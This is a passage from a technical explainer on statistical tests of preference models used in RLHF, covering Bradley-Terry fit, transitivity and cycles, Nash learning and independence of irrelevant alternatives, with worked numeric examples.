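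Each pair also needs repeated judgements, because cycles appear by chance even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. If A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, one judgement per pair produces the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" with probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10, or 5.6%. The reverse cycle has probability 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90, also 5.6%, so about 11% of such triples would look cyclic. Under this model, the figure reaches its maximum of 25% when all three scores are equal.

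*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models' preferences among films, accounts for this. It compares the share of cycles with the shares expected from a fair coin and from choices simulated using the fitted Bradley-Terry scores. It also tests the scores' predictions on held-out pairs and repeats the procedure five times for each model.

Annotator identities matter because votes from one person are not independent samples of the population. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists about 339,000 conversations from 143 people in Anthropic's dataset, or roughly 2,400 per person, and about 243,000 from 90,000 people on its own website, or fewer than three each. Anthropic's dataset is better for studying individuals, while the website reaches a broader population. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that researchers cannot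 identify hidden types of annotator from pairwise choices alone, which makes identities more useful.

Researchers should vary and record the order in which readers see the responses. Suppose that three responses are equally good, but readers comparing any two pick the first one 60% of the time. If A always comes before B, B before C, and C before A, the data will show a cycle in which each response beats the next 60% of the time, purely because of the order. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the Bradley-Terry model with an extra term for position, which can account for such an effect.

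Wording needs the same treatment. The film study asked four large models its question in four wordings, with 4,000 comparisons for each. The fourth wording asked how well a film suited an audience rather than how good it was, and the researchers expected it to change the ranking. Including it helps show whether the method can detect a change in meaning.

### Testing the whole model

The two cycles in the example above each had a probability of 5.6%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, every loop must be equally likely in both directions. This is another form of Good's rule that odds multiply along a chain. Makur and Singh (2024) base a formal test on it in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*.

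They estimate a strength for each item, work out the win rate that the strengths imply for each pair, and add up the squared differences from the observed rates, with more weight on pairs of strong items. Squaring a noisy rate would overstate the misfit, so they estimate the square of a win rate as:

wins × (wins − 1) / (judgements × (judgements − 1))

When a pair has only one judgement, this is zero divided by zero, so the test leaves out any pair with fewer than two. An ordinary RLHF dataset has only one judgement per pair, so the test would leave out every pair and the statistic would be zero whatever the annotators had chosen.

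"Minimax" means that Makur and Singh assess the test by its worst case, adding the highest chance of a false alarm to the highest chance of missing a violation. If people judge every pair of n items k times, the smallest typical error in the win rates that a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), so four times as many judgements per pair halve it. To set the threshold for rejecting the model, the researchers can simulate many datasets from Bradley-Terry models and use the misfit that only 5% of them exceed.

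Makur and Singh applied the test to sports results. For eight cricket teams between 1999 and 2017, the misfit exceeded the threshold over most of the periods they examined, partly because of a strong home advantage. The model fitted fifteen American football teams much better over a few seasons but failed over longer periods, probably because the teams' strengths changed. Preference data could fail the test for similar reasons, such as order effects or a changing group of annotators, so a failed test does not show which assumption is wrong.

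Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extended the approach to any chosen link function and applied it to votes from Chatbot Arena. They repeatedly split the votes in half at random, fitted scores to one half, and measured the misfit on the other. The misfit exceeded the threshold in about 10% of splits for small groups of language models and about 60% for 21 models. The logistic and normal curves both fitted small groups well and large groups badly.

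These are real human judgements of language-model output, so the result is more relevant to RLHF than the sports data. But the test scores whole language models, using win rates averaged over many prompts and users, so scores for individual responses to one prompt could fit better or worse. A test with more models can also detect smaller departures, which may explain part of the rise from 10% to 60%.

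A leaderboard can still use the scores after such a failure. Chiang and colleagues point out that the fitted scores converge to definite values, with valid error margins, even when the Bradley-Terry model is false. The scores then give the model's best approximation to the win rates, and the ranking can depend on the choice of approximation. Makur and Singh construct an example with two items in a large field. The first loses 58% of its comparisons with half the field, the second loses almost every comparison with 8% of the field, and each breaks even against the rest. Both have average win rates of about 46%, and the second item's is very slightly higher, but the Bradley-Terry method ranks the first item above it.

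### Testing the curve

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) keeps one score per player but allows any link function that never falls as the score gap grows. The method starts from the logistic curve, then alternates between fitting the scores to the win rates with the curve fixed and refitting the curve with the scores fixed. To refit the curve, it sorts the pairs by score gap and, wherever a wider gap goes with a lower win rate, averages the win rates of the neighbouring pairs. Yamasaki then compares the model's predictions with those of the ordinary Bradley-Terry model on pairs of players who have not met.

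This evidence comes from held-out predictions rather than a formal hypothesis test. In simulations where the true curve was not logistic, the flexible version predicted better in many settings. When data were plentiful, Yamasaki attributes the gain to the ordinary model's use of the wrong curve. When data were scarce, the likely cause was that the ordinary model had fitted extreme scores to a handful of results, which would happen even if the logistic curve were correct. The flexible version had a similar weakness, because too many rounds of updating made its predictions worse.

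On football and baseball results from one season, the flexible version predicted win rates better only when a small share of the pairs was available for fitting. On tennis results, it did better across a wider range. The 2,944 tennis matches cover only 2,522 of the 104,196 possible pairs, but each player still averages about 13 matches. Yamasaki suggests that a wrong logistic curve may explain the tennis result, but acknowledges that this is hard to verify. The method still gives each player a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle, and a good fit would not be evidence that cycles are absent.

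### Testing transitivity

Weak stochastic transitivity, the basic form of transitivity, requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, where "beats" means winning at least half the time. Most tests assume that it holds and look for evidence against it, so finding none is not evidence of transitivity. Suppose that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 55% of the time. Twenty judgements of each pair would typically split about 11 to 9, and the test would find no violation because that split is indistinguishable from coin tossing.

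Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the burden of proof. The starting hypothesis is that transitivity fails, and the data have to overturn it. With three items and n judgements of each pair, the test works with the share of wins going round the loop: A over B, B over C, and C over A. A cycle means that the true rates all lie on the same side of one half, or on the boundary. The distance of each observed share x from one half is:

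D(x) = 2n × [x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))]

The researcher adds up D separately for the shares above and below one half, and takes the smaller total as the statistic. This measures how much the data would have to change to allow a cycle. If the statistic exceeds about 4.23, the researcher can conclude with a 5% risk of error that transitivity holds.

Suppose that out of 100 judgements of each pair, people choose A over B 60 times, B over C 60 times, and A over C 58 times. The shares round the loop are then 0.60 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C, and 0.42 for C over A. The two shares above one half contribute 8.05 in total, and the one below contributes 2.57. The statistic is the smaller figure, 2.57, which is too low for the test to confirm transitivity even though the observed choices contain no cycle. The same shares from 200 judgements of each pair would double the statistic to 5.14,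 which is enough to confirm it.

The critical value comes from the hardest case, in which preferences are evenly split on two of the pairs and completely one-sided on the third. With more than three items, the researcher computes the statistic for every triple and keeps the smallest. Toyoda proves that the critical value of 4.23 remains valid for any number of items, provided each pair has enough judgements. However, one nearly even triple can prevent a positive result for the whole set.

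The test requires independent judgements and the same number of judgements for every pair, so it does not yet apply to sparse data. Passing it also supports a much weaker claim than the Bradley-Terry model. Counts of 75, 75 and 65 out of 100 give a statistic of 9.14 and pass comfortably, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts 90 for the last pair given the first two.

### How many judgements a test needs

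If one model predicts a rate p and another predicts q, the number of judgements needed to tell them apart is approximately:

[(1.96 √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(q(1 − q))) / (q − p)]²

This gives a 5% chance of rejecting p when p is true and an 80% chance of rejecting it when q is true. The table applies the formula to comparisons between A and C. In the first three rows, A beats B and B beats C, each exactly 75% of the time.

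| What the researcher wants to tell apart | Rates at which A beats C | Judgements of A against C |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve or normal curve | 90% or 91.1% | 5,300 |
| Normal curve with equal noise, or with no variation in impressions of B | 91.1% or 83% | 115 |
| Bradley-Terry model, or the lowest rate that strong stochastic transitivity allows | 90% or 75% | 40 |
| An even split, or a 60% preference for C that would complete a cycle | 50% or 40% | 195 |

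The figure of 5,300 applies only if the two 75% rates are known. If the researcher has to estimate them as well, the test takes about 10,000 judgements of each pair, or 30,000 in all. Statisticians have long known that the curves are hard to separate. *Choosing between logit and probit models* (Giles, 2016) describes tests that David Cox and a colleague designed in 1967 to separate them, and these also need relatively large samples.

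The normal and logistic curves are easier to tell apart using pairs of responses that are further apart in quality. Feiveson (2010), in *probit vs. logit*, finds that the matched curves differ most where the normal one reaches 97.9% and the logistic one 97.0%. Telling those rates apart takes a little over 2,000 judgements. At such extremes, however, an occasional careless click could hide the difference.

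Measuring the shape of the curve in its middle range is therefore a poor use of an annotation budget. The money is better spent testing whether responses fit on one scale, whether some are noisier to judge than others, and whether order or wording changes the choice, since all of these can alter the scores much more. It is also better to spread the judgements over many prompts, since one triple of replies to a nervous presenter may be unusual. Collecting 20 judgements of each pair in 300 triples would take 18,000 judgements, fewer than it takes to choose between the logistic and normal curves on a single triple.

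## Transitivity and whether responses fit on one scale

A reward model gives each response one number, so it can represent people's choices only if the responses to a prompt fit on one scale from worst to best. Changing the link function doesn't remove this requirement, because a single set of scores can't reproduce a cycle, such as people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

### What a single score implies

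If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A's win rate against C to be at least the larger of the other two win rates. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) also defines a moderate version, which uses the smaller of the two.

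Any model with one score per response and one increasing link function implies all three. Let the scores be a, b and c, and let F be the link function, with F(0) = 1/2. If A beats B at least half the time, a is at least as large as b, and likewise b is at least as large as c. The gap between A and C is then the sum of two gaps that are both zero or more:

a − c = (a − b) + (b − c)

If a ≥ b ≥ c, then a − c is at least as large as both a − b and b − c. Because F is increasing, F(a − c) is also at least as large as both F(a − b) and F(b − c). This is strong stochastic transitivity, which implies the moderate and weak forms.

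The conditions differ a good deal in what they allow. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time:

| Assumption | Rate at which A beats C |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 85.7% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 80% or more |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | 60% or more |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 50% or more |
| Each choice follows some transitive ranking, but the ranking can change between choices | 40% or more |

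The proof uses the same curve for every pair. This is justified if the noise in people's impressions is independent and has the same distribution for every response, but not every random utility model assumes this. Suppose the noise is normal, impressions of B never vary, and impressions of C vary three times as much as those of A. The 80% and 60% rates then imply that A beats C only 69% of the time, which violates the strong condition but not the weak one.

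If the noise also differs in shape, even the weak condition can fail. Suppose annotators are equally likely to rate A 2, 4 or 9, to rate B 1, 6 or 8, and to rate C 3, 5 or 7. A rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B with probability 5/9, and the same holds for B over C and for C over A. The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model can represent this cycle, but it would give all three responses a final score of 5.

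### Fitting scores to a cycle

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, and that annotators judge every pair equally often. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores must give each response the same expected number of wins as in the data. Each response wins 2/3 of its comparisons with one rival and 1/3 with the other, so it wins half overall. Equal scores reproduce this, and the fitted model predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is:

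−log(1/2) = 0.693

A model that predicted the true rates would have a loss of:

−(2/3) log(2/3) − (1/3) log(1/3) = 0.637

The fitted model predicts the winner correctly half the time, when two-thirds is possible. Its loss is only 0.057 above the lowest possible, and the gap drops to 0.020 if each response beats the next 60% of the time. Developers who watch the loss could therefore easily miss a cycle. Because the three responses have equal scores, training with a KL penalty also leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

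The result is worse if the data contain no comparisons of A with C. The model then fits a score gap of log 2 between A and B and the same gap between B and C, so it predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true rate is 33%. The scores therefore depend on which pairs the developers collected.

### Tversky's gambles and the reply

The psychologist Amos Tversky produced the best-known evidence that people's choices can form cycles. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he tested whether an experimenter could produce reliable violations of transitivity, not whether preferences are generally transitive.

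The five gambles in the main experiment ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize. Cards showed the prize as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better odds when the gambles were far apart.

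Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern went on to the main experiment. They judged each pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and five of those violations were significant by Tversky's test. The first student preferred each gamble to the next one down the list between 75% and 85% of the time, yet chose the last over the first 85% of the time. Another student described following the expected rule almost exactly, but doubted that it would lead to intransitive choices.

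An annotator could compare responses in the same way, choosing the friendlier one unless the gap in accuracy was too large to ignore. But the experiment can't be used to estimate how often this would happen, because Tversky selected both the gambles and the participants to produce cycles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, and only 6 did when the steps in probability were larger.

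Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reply that such data need not come from intransitive preferences. They imagine an academic adviser who ranks three meeting places, A, B and C, by how near they are. On Mondays, when the adviser teaches near A, the ranking is A, B, C. On Wednesdays it is B, C, A, and on Fridays it is C, A, B. Over many weeks the adviser chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, although each day's ranking is transitive.

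A changing ranking cannot produce just any pattern. If every choice follows some transitive ranking, then:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

In any single ranking, the first two terms can both be 1 only if the third is also 1, so neither the total nor its average over many rankings can exceed 1. In a cycle where each option beats the next at the same rate, that rate can be at most two-thirds, so the adviser's cycle is as strong as possible. Some patterns without a cycle also exceed the limit. Rates of 90% for A over B, 90% for B over C and 70% for A over C give a total of 1.1, although they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

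Regenwetter and colleagues applied this limit to 107 data sets of choices pooled across people. Many of the data sets came from studies designed to produce cycles, but only four violated the limit significantly, about as many as chance would produce at a 5% error rate. The researchers put limited weight on this result because some of the studies may not have kept each person's choices independent. Passing the test is also weak evidence that individuals are transitive. If half of a group cycled in one direction and half in the other, the pooled rates would all be 50% and the group would pass.

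They also cite a 1985 reanalysis which found that only one of Tversky's violations of weak transitivity was significant under the correct test. The first student's choices do exceed the limit for changing rankings, since the sum for the first, fourth and fifth gambles is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But with 20 choices per pair, the standard error of this sum is about 0.16, so this result alone could easily be chance. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of the gambling task and find many people who violate weak transitivity in the predicted way, though other replications have found few.

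Whether the adviser is rational matters to a psychologist, but a reward model gives the three meeting places equal scores either way, because it is fitted to the overall rates. The reason for the adviser's choices does affect what developers can do about the problem. If they knew which day it was, they could include it in the prompt, and one score per place would be enough for each day. That would not work for someone who compares options by Tversky's rule.

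### Cycles in judgements of language-model output

#### Human annotators

There is little direct evidence on whether preferences are transitive when people compare several responses to the same prompt, which is the case that matters most for RLHF. A search found no published cycle rates for human annotators. Most preference datasets cannot be used to calculate them because they contain only two responses per prompt.

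Even a large dataset with several answers per question may be unsuitable for testing transitivity. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions, but it reports no cycle rate for the human labels. Most of the labels come from discussion sites such as Reddit. For these, the dataset counts one comment as preferred to another if it appeared later and still has a higher vote total. Such labels can never form a cycle, because the preferred comment always has the higher total. Their transitivity comes from the labelling rule and is no evidence about how people compare answers.

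#### AI judges

Jahan and colleagues did measure cycles in the choices of three language models acting as judges:

| Judge | Cycle rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% |

A judge that chose at random would produce cycles in between a third and a half of the triples this test includes, depending on how the test treats an answer that loses both of the first two comparisons. This is higher than the usual benchmark of 25% because the test excludes triples in which one answer wins both of those comparisons, which makes a cycle impossible. All three judges produced far fewer cycles than random choice would. Swapping the order of the answers made the two judges with the most cycles less accurate, so sensitivity to order may explain some of their cycles. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current judges may behave differently.

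*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* argues that most such cycles are noise. The 2024 paper reports that deleting cycles from evaluators' preferences improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning. But all three tasks need a consistent order, so deleting cycles could help even if the cycles reflected real preferences.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, directly tested whether a single ranking with noise was enough to predict models' preferences. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair from a set of 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They repeated each comparison with four prompts and with the items in both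 orders.

For each task, they ranked the items by Borda count, which is an item's average win rate against all the others. For every three items in that order, they measured how far the first item's win rate over the third fell below the minimum that strong stochastic transitivity requires. To estimate how large a shortfall chance would produce, they fitted win rate as an increasing function of the difference in Borda count and simulated 1,000 datasets from the fitted curve.

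The observed shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case, even when the prompt and order were fixed. With these controls, the typical excess was between 1 and 9 percentage points in all but one of the reported cases. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

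Chawla and colleagues conclude that no random utility model can explain these choices, but they use that term only for models with independent, identically distributed noise. Their test does not rule out models in which noise is larger for some items than for others. Choices can also violate strong transitivity without forming a cycle, as the 69% example above shows.

Their own explanation resembles the adviser's changing ranking. In their mixture model, each choice comes from one of up to five sets of Bradley-Terry scores, with some chance of a random answer. On pairs not used for fitting, the mixture usually predicted win rates at least as well as a single set of scores. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas and small or absent for jokes and populations.

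Several rankings do not always reflect several sets of values. In two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices, Denver is the third-largest American city on the list, while in the dominant one it is 41st. For Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, the first test rejected a single ranking, but the mixture model fitted only one. Unequal noise might explain the discrepancy. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate multiple rankings from correlated noise.

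#### Leaderboards

Cycles between whole language models differ from cycles between single responses, because each model's win rate averages over many prompts and voters. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) counted cycles in the majority results for 57 models on Chatbot Arena. It found 393 among 29,260 possible triples, or 1.3%, although a triple could not form a cycle if any two of its models were never compared. A smaller, more controlled evaluation of 11 models had 19 cycles among 165 triples, or 11.5%. It had only about 52 votes per pair, so chance may have reversed some close results. Random choices would produce cycles in about 25% of triples in both cases.

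Strong and weak language models differ in quality on many kinds of prompt, which helps keep their overall ranking consistent. But several samples from one model can be similar in overall quality and differ mainly in style or emphasis. A low cycle rate on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that the comparisons used to train a reward model are transitive. Pooling votes from different people can also create cycles that are absent from each person's own preferences.

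### Dropping the single scale

#### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy writes a response to the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that a person prefers its response to the other's. The aim is to find a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time:

maximise over policies π the lowest value, over rivals π′, of P(π beats π′)

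The method needs these pairwise probabilities, but they don't have to come from scores. In the two-thirds cycle, a policy that always writes A loses two-thirds of the time to one that always writes C. The solution is a policy that writes each response a third of the time, which wins exactly half the time against any other policy.

The 2025 paper *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that a cycle must exist if no response beats every other by a majority. It also notes that one response can beat every other even when there is a cycle among the rest. When such a winning response exists, the solution to the game is to always write it, and accurate Bradley-Terry scores would also rank it first.

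The two approaches can differ more when a cycle is uneven. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. A has the highest average win rate, at 65%, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons ranks it first. The Nash solution gives C two-thirds of the time and A and B a sixth each, because a policy that relied on A would lose to C. But when a user receives a single response, there is no rival policy to beat. Choosing the Nash solution over the highest average is a decision about the system's goal, and a better fit to the data cannot settle it.

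Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a practical training method of this type in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. Each round of training raises the probability of responses that tend to beat the policy's current output. For their version, they prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the Nash solution. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

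A model that takes two responses as input can learn any pattern of preferences, but the number of evaluations needed to compare every pair grows with the square of the number of responses. For 500 responses, that is 124,750 evaluations, while a reward model, which scores each response separately, needs 500.

#### Responses as vectors

General preference models avoid most of this cost by reading each response once and giving it a vector, a short list of numbers. A fixed formula then turns any two vectors into the log-odds of choosing one response over the other. With two numbers per response, the formula is:

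log-odds of A over B = k × (A₁B₂ − A₂B₁)

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the log-odds, as it should. If the vectors for A, B and C have length 1 and point a third of a turn apart, setting k to 0.80 makes the log-odds of each over the next 0.80 × 0.866 = 0.693, or log 2. This reproduces the cycle in which each response beats the next two-thirds of the time. The formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when every response's vector is (−score, −1) and k is 1, because it then gives A's score minus B's.

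Vectors of two numbers cannot represent every pattern of preferences. In this arrangement, a response beats only those whose vectors lie within half a turn of its own in one direction. The vectors of three responses in a cycle surround the centre, so no fourth response can beat all three. Huang and colleagues prove that vectors of four or more numbers can represent some cases of this kind, but that for any fixed number of entries, some cycles cannot be represented.

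#### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Huang and colleagues address this by adding an ordinary score to the formula:

log-odds of A over B = (score of A − score of B) + cyclic term

An example with three responses shows how to separate the two parts. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 65% of the time. The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 1.10, 1.10 and −0.62. Differences between scores would add up to zero round this loop, but these log-odds add up to 1.58. A third of that total, 0.53, is the cyclic part of each comparison. Subtracting it leaves 0.57, 0.57 and −1.14, which fit three scores spaced 0.57 apart. There is a cyclic part even though the majority preferences contain no cycle. Okahara and colleagues study dominance among animals with a general version of this split, which is unique when it covers every pair.

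On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model picks good responses over bad ones, the combined model modestly improved accuracy:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Best vector-only model | Score plus cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

These gains are weak evidence that people's preferences contain cycles. Most of the benchmark tests whether a model can separate good answers from bad ones, which one scale can handle. Design changes unrelated to cycles also had effects of similar size. On the larger model, two variants with a component removed scored 71.04% and 71.25%, higher than the complete model. The cyclic term also seems to have absorbed part of the ranking in one trained model, where the vectors averaged about (0.13, −0.51) instead of the zero that the theory requires.

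Huang and colleagues also used these preference models to train policies. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts graded by another language model, the policy trained with the Gemma 2B version of their full method had a win rate of 46.8%, compared with 42.1% for the vector-only model and 40.9% for Bradley-Terry. The full method gives the ranking extra weight early in training. Its formula doubles the score difference and ignores the cyclic term in the first round, and still gives the score difference almost four times the weight of the cyclic term in the third. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the schedule or the stronger ranking.

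Models that allow cyclic preferences have succeeded most clearly on artificial cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds its test cases from responses rated separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It compares A with B on one quality and B with C on another, choosing the qualities so that the results form a loop. Huang and colleagues built similar data, adding a response that beats all the others, and found that their model learned the pattern faster than a vector-only model with four numbers per response. No annotator made the choices in these loops, so the tests show only that the models can represent a cycle when one exists.

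## Independence of irrelevant alternatives and the effect of other options

Even when responses fit on one scale, the choice between two of them may depend on what else is available. Luce's choice rule excludes this through IIA, which has an exact form for any two sets of options that both contain x and y:

P(x from the first set) / P(y from the first set) = P(x from the second set) / P(y from the second set)

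### The two buses

The economist Gerard Debreu criticised the rule in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example used a Debussy quartet and one Beethoven symphony under two conductors, but economists now usually illustrate the same point with buses.

Suppose a traveller takes a car or a red bus with probability 1/2 each. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, times and fare. The traveller doesn't care about colour, so the two buses are equally likely. Under IIA, the car and the red bus must also stay equally likely, so the car's probability falls to 1/3, even though the new bus differs from the old one only in colour. A sensible prediction would leave the car at 1/2 and give each bus 1/4, but IIA forbids this because the odds of the car against the red bus would rise from 1 to 2.

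The logit model makes this mistake because it draws the noise for each option independently. A traveller in the model who finds the red bus unappealing today may still be attracted to the identical blue one, even though a real traveller's reason for avoiding the red bus, such as a heavy suitcase, can count against both.

A group's choices can also break the rule even when each member chooses consistently. If half of all travellers always drive and the rest pick a bus at random, adding the blue bus doubles the group's odds of choosing the car over the red bus. According to Stanford's textbook, IIA fails systematically when preferences differ across users or contexts. RLHF developers routinely pool choices from many annotators.

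### Models in which similar options share noise

Economists responded with models in which similar options share some of their noise. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, uses the bus paradox to introduce one of them. A nested logit model puts similar options into a group, or nest. If the car and both buses have equal scores, the car's share is:

1 / (1 + 2^τ)

Here τ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how independent the noise is within the nest. The car's share is 1/3 at τ = 1, as in the logit model, rises to 41% at τ = 0.5, and approaches 1/2 as τ approaches 0. The analyst has to decide in advance which options belong in the same nest, and this is harder when the options are paragraphs of advice than when they are buses.

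The correlated probit model uses normal noise and allows any pattern of correlation between options. If the noise for the two buses has a correlation of 0.9, the car gets 45%. But each option beats each of the others half the time in a direct comparison, whatever the correlation, so pairwise choices can't be used to estimate the correlation. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that with three or more options, infinitely many versions of the model fit the same pairwise rates. It also proves that asking people to pick the best of three options is enough to determine the correlations.

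Their experiments suggest that the practical gain from modelling correlations varies. The experiments used a person's ranking of four items to predict which of two others that person would prefer. On artificial data with strong correlations and equal average scores, the correlated model was right 79% of the time and the logit model 50%. On real preferences for films, jokes and sushi, the correlated model gained at most about two percentage points, because some items were generally more popular than others. The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. The logit model's best two-item sushi menu had two kinds of tuna, while the correlated model's had tuna and sea urchin. More people found their favourite on the correlated model's menu.

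### Arrow's condition of the same name

The economist Kenneth Arrow used the same name for a condition on voting rules. It requires that a group's ranking of x against y depend only on how each member ranks x against y, and not on where anyone ranks z. Unlike Luce's condition, which describes how people choose, Arrow's is a standard for combining their preferences.

Two criticisms of RLHF seem to contradict each other because they use "IIA" for different conditions. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) objects that RLHF assumes IIA, meaning Luce's condition, which the fitted choice model satisfies but people do not. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) objects that RLHF violates IIA, meaning Arrow's condition, which the paper holds that a good method of combining preferences should satisfy. The criticisms from Stanford and from Cherapanamjeri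 and colleagues also concern Luce's condition.

### How similar responses split the vote

Xu and colleagues argue that choices between texts are bound to violate Luce's rule, because almost any response has others that say nearly the same thing. Suppose a language model has to guess someone's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs to cats. "Dog" should win half the time against "cat", and adding "feline" as a third option should not change that, but Luce's rule reduces the share for "dog" to a third.

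Their main example also works with the replies to the nervous presenter. Suppose 60% of annotators want a warm reply, 40% want a blunt one, and nobody cares about the exact wording. If a query shows two warm replies and one blunt one, the warm vote splits evenly, so each warm reply gets 30% of the choices and the blunt one gets 40%. A reward model fitted with Luce's rule then scores the blunt reply higher than either warm one by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. With only one warm reply in the query, it would score the warm reply higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

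This error carries over to the policy. With a KL penalty weight of 0.5, training on the pairs multiplies a warm reply's odds against the blunt one by 2.25, but training on the sets of three divides those odds by 1.78. The policy then shifts towards the blunt reply, which fewer people want.

Xu and colleagues derive a general condition for this failure. Across mixed queries, which contain both kinds of response, the popular kind gets the lower score if its share of annotators' choices is smaller than its share of the responses. Suppose the starting model writes the popular kind 80% of the time. In mixed queries with four responses, the popular kind then makes up 66% of the responses on average, so it gets the lower score even if 60% of annotators prefer it. A starting model that already favours popular responses can therefore make the problem worse. In mixed queries with two responses, each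 kind makes up half, so any majority of annotators is enough to give the popular kind the higher score.

In simulations with these figures, both DPO and the standard method with a separate reward model learned to produce the popular kind when trained on pairs and the unpopular kind when trained on larger sets. With enough data, the policies did so almost every time. The result is this extreme partly because the KL penalty in this set-up matters less as the dataset grows.

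Some learning algorithms fail even when people compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning, for example, trains the policy so that the relative probabilities of two responses match how often people choose each one. If people split 60 to 40 between two kinds of response, each popular response should be 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. With 10 popular responses and 100 unpopular ones, the policy produces a popular one only 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because a long idea can be worded in more ways than a short one. Standard RLHF avoids this problem because it adjusts the starting model's probabilities, which are already divided among the different wordings.

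None of this evidence comes from human annotators. The simulations use a constructed population, and the one experiment with real language models used GPT-4 as the annotator. The question was whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and GPT-4 compared short answers from GPT-3.5 with fuller ones. Its instructions were to pick a concise answer 30% of the time and otherwise to pick the answer that was best for learning about the question. A reward model trained on pairs of answers agreed with the simulated annotators about 70% of the time. One trained on sets of one short answer and three fuller ones agreed less than half the time and tended to score the short answers higher.

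This experiment shows that the failure can occur in a real neural network. But the instructions to GPT-4 created two camps, each with little reason to prefer one answer of its favoured kind over another, and this splits the vote. It is unclear how often human annotators are this indifferent.

### A third option that changes the winner

Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated five voters choosing a favourite colour. Two ranked red first, green second and blue last, and three ranked blue first, red second and green last. When the only options were red and blue, blue won by three votes to two. They trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with RLHF on 2,048 simulated comparisons between red and blue, and it almost always answered blue. When they added green and trained the model on pairs drawn from all three colours, it almost always answered red, although no voter had changed their mind about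 red and blue.

The reversal occurs because Bradley-Terry scores rank options by their average win rate when every pair is compared equally often. With green included, red wins 7 of the 10 votes in its two comparisons, and blue wins 6. The best-fitting scores imply that red beats blue 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. Red's score is only about 0.31 higher than blue's, but the researchers set the KL penalty to zero, so the policy learned to answer red almost every time.

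Adding an option differs slightly from Arrow's formal test, which keeps the options fixed and changes people's opinions of those other than the two being compared. The example fails that test too, because if the two red supporters moved green from second place to last, blue would lead again, with 8 wins to red's 7.

Nash learning aims for what voting theory calls a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the options that no other set can beat more than half the time. The researchers trained another copy of the model towards this solution. It almost always answered blue, whether or not green was an option, because a majority prefers blue to each of the other colours.

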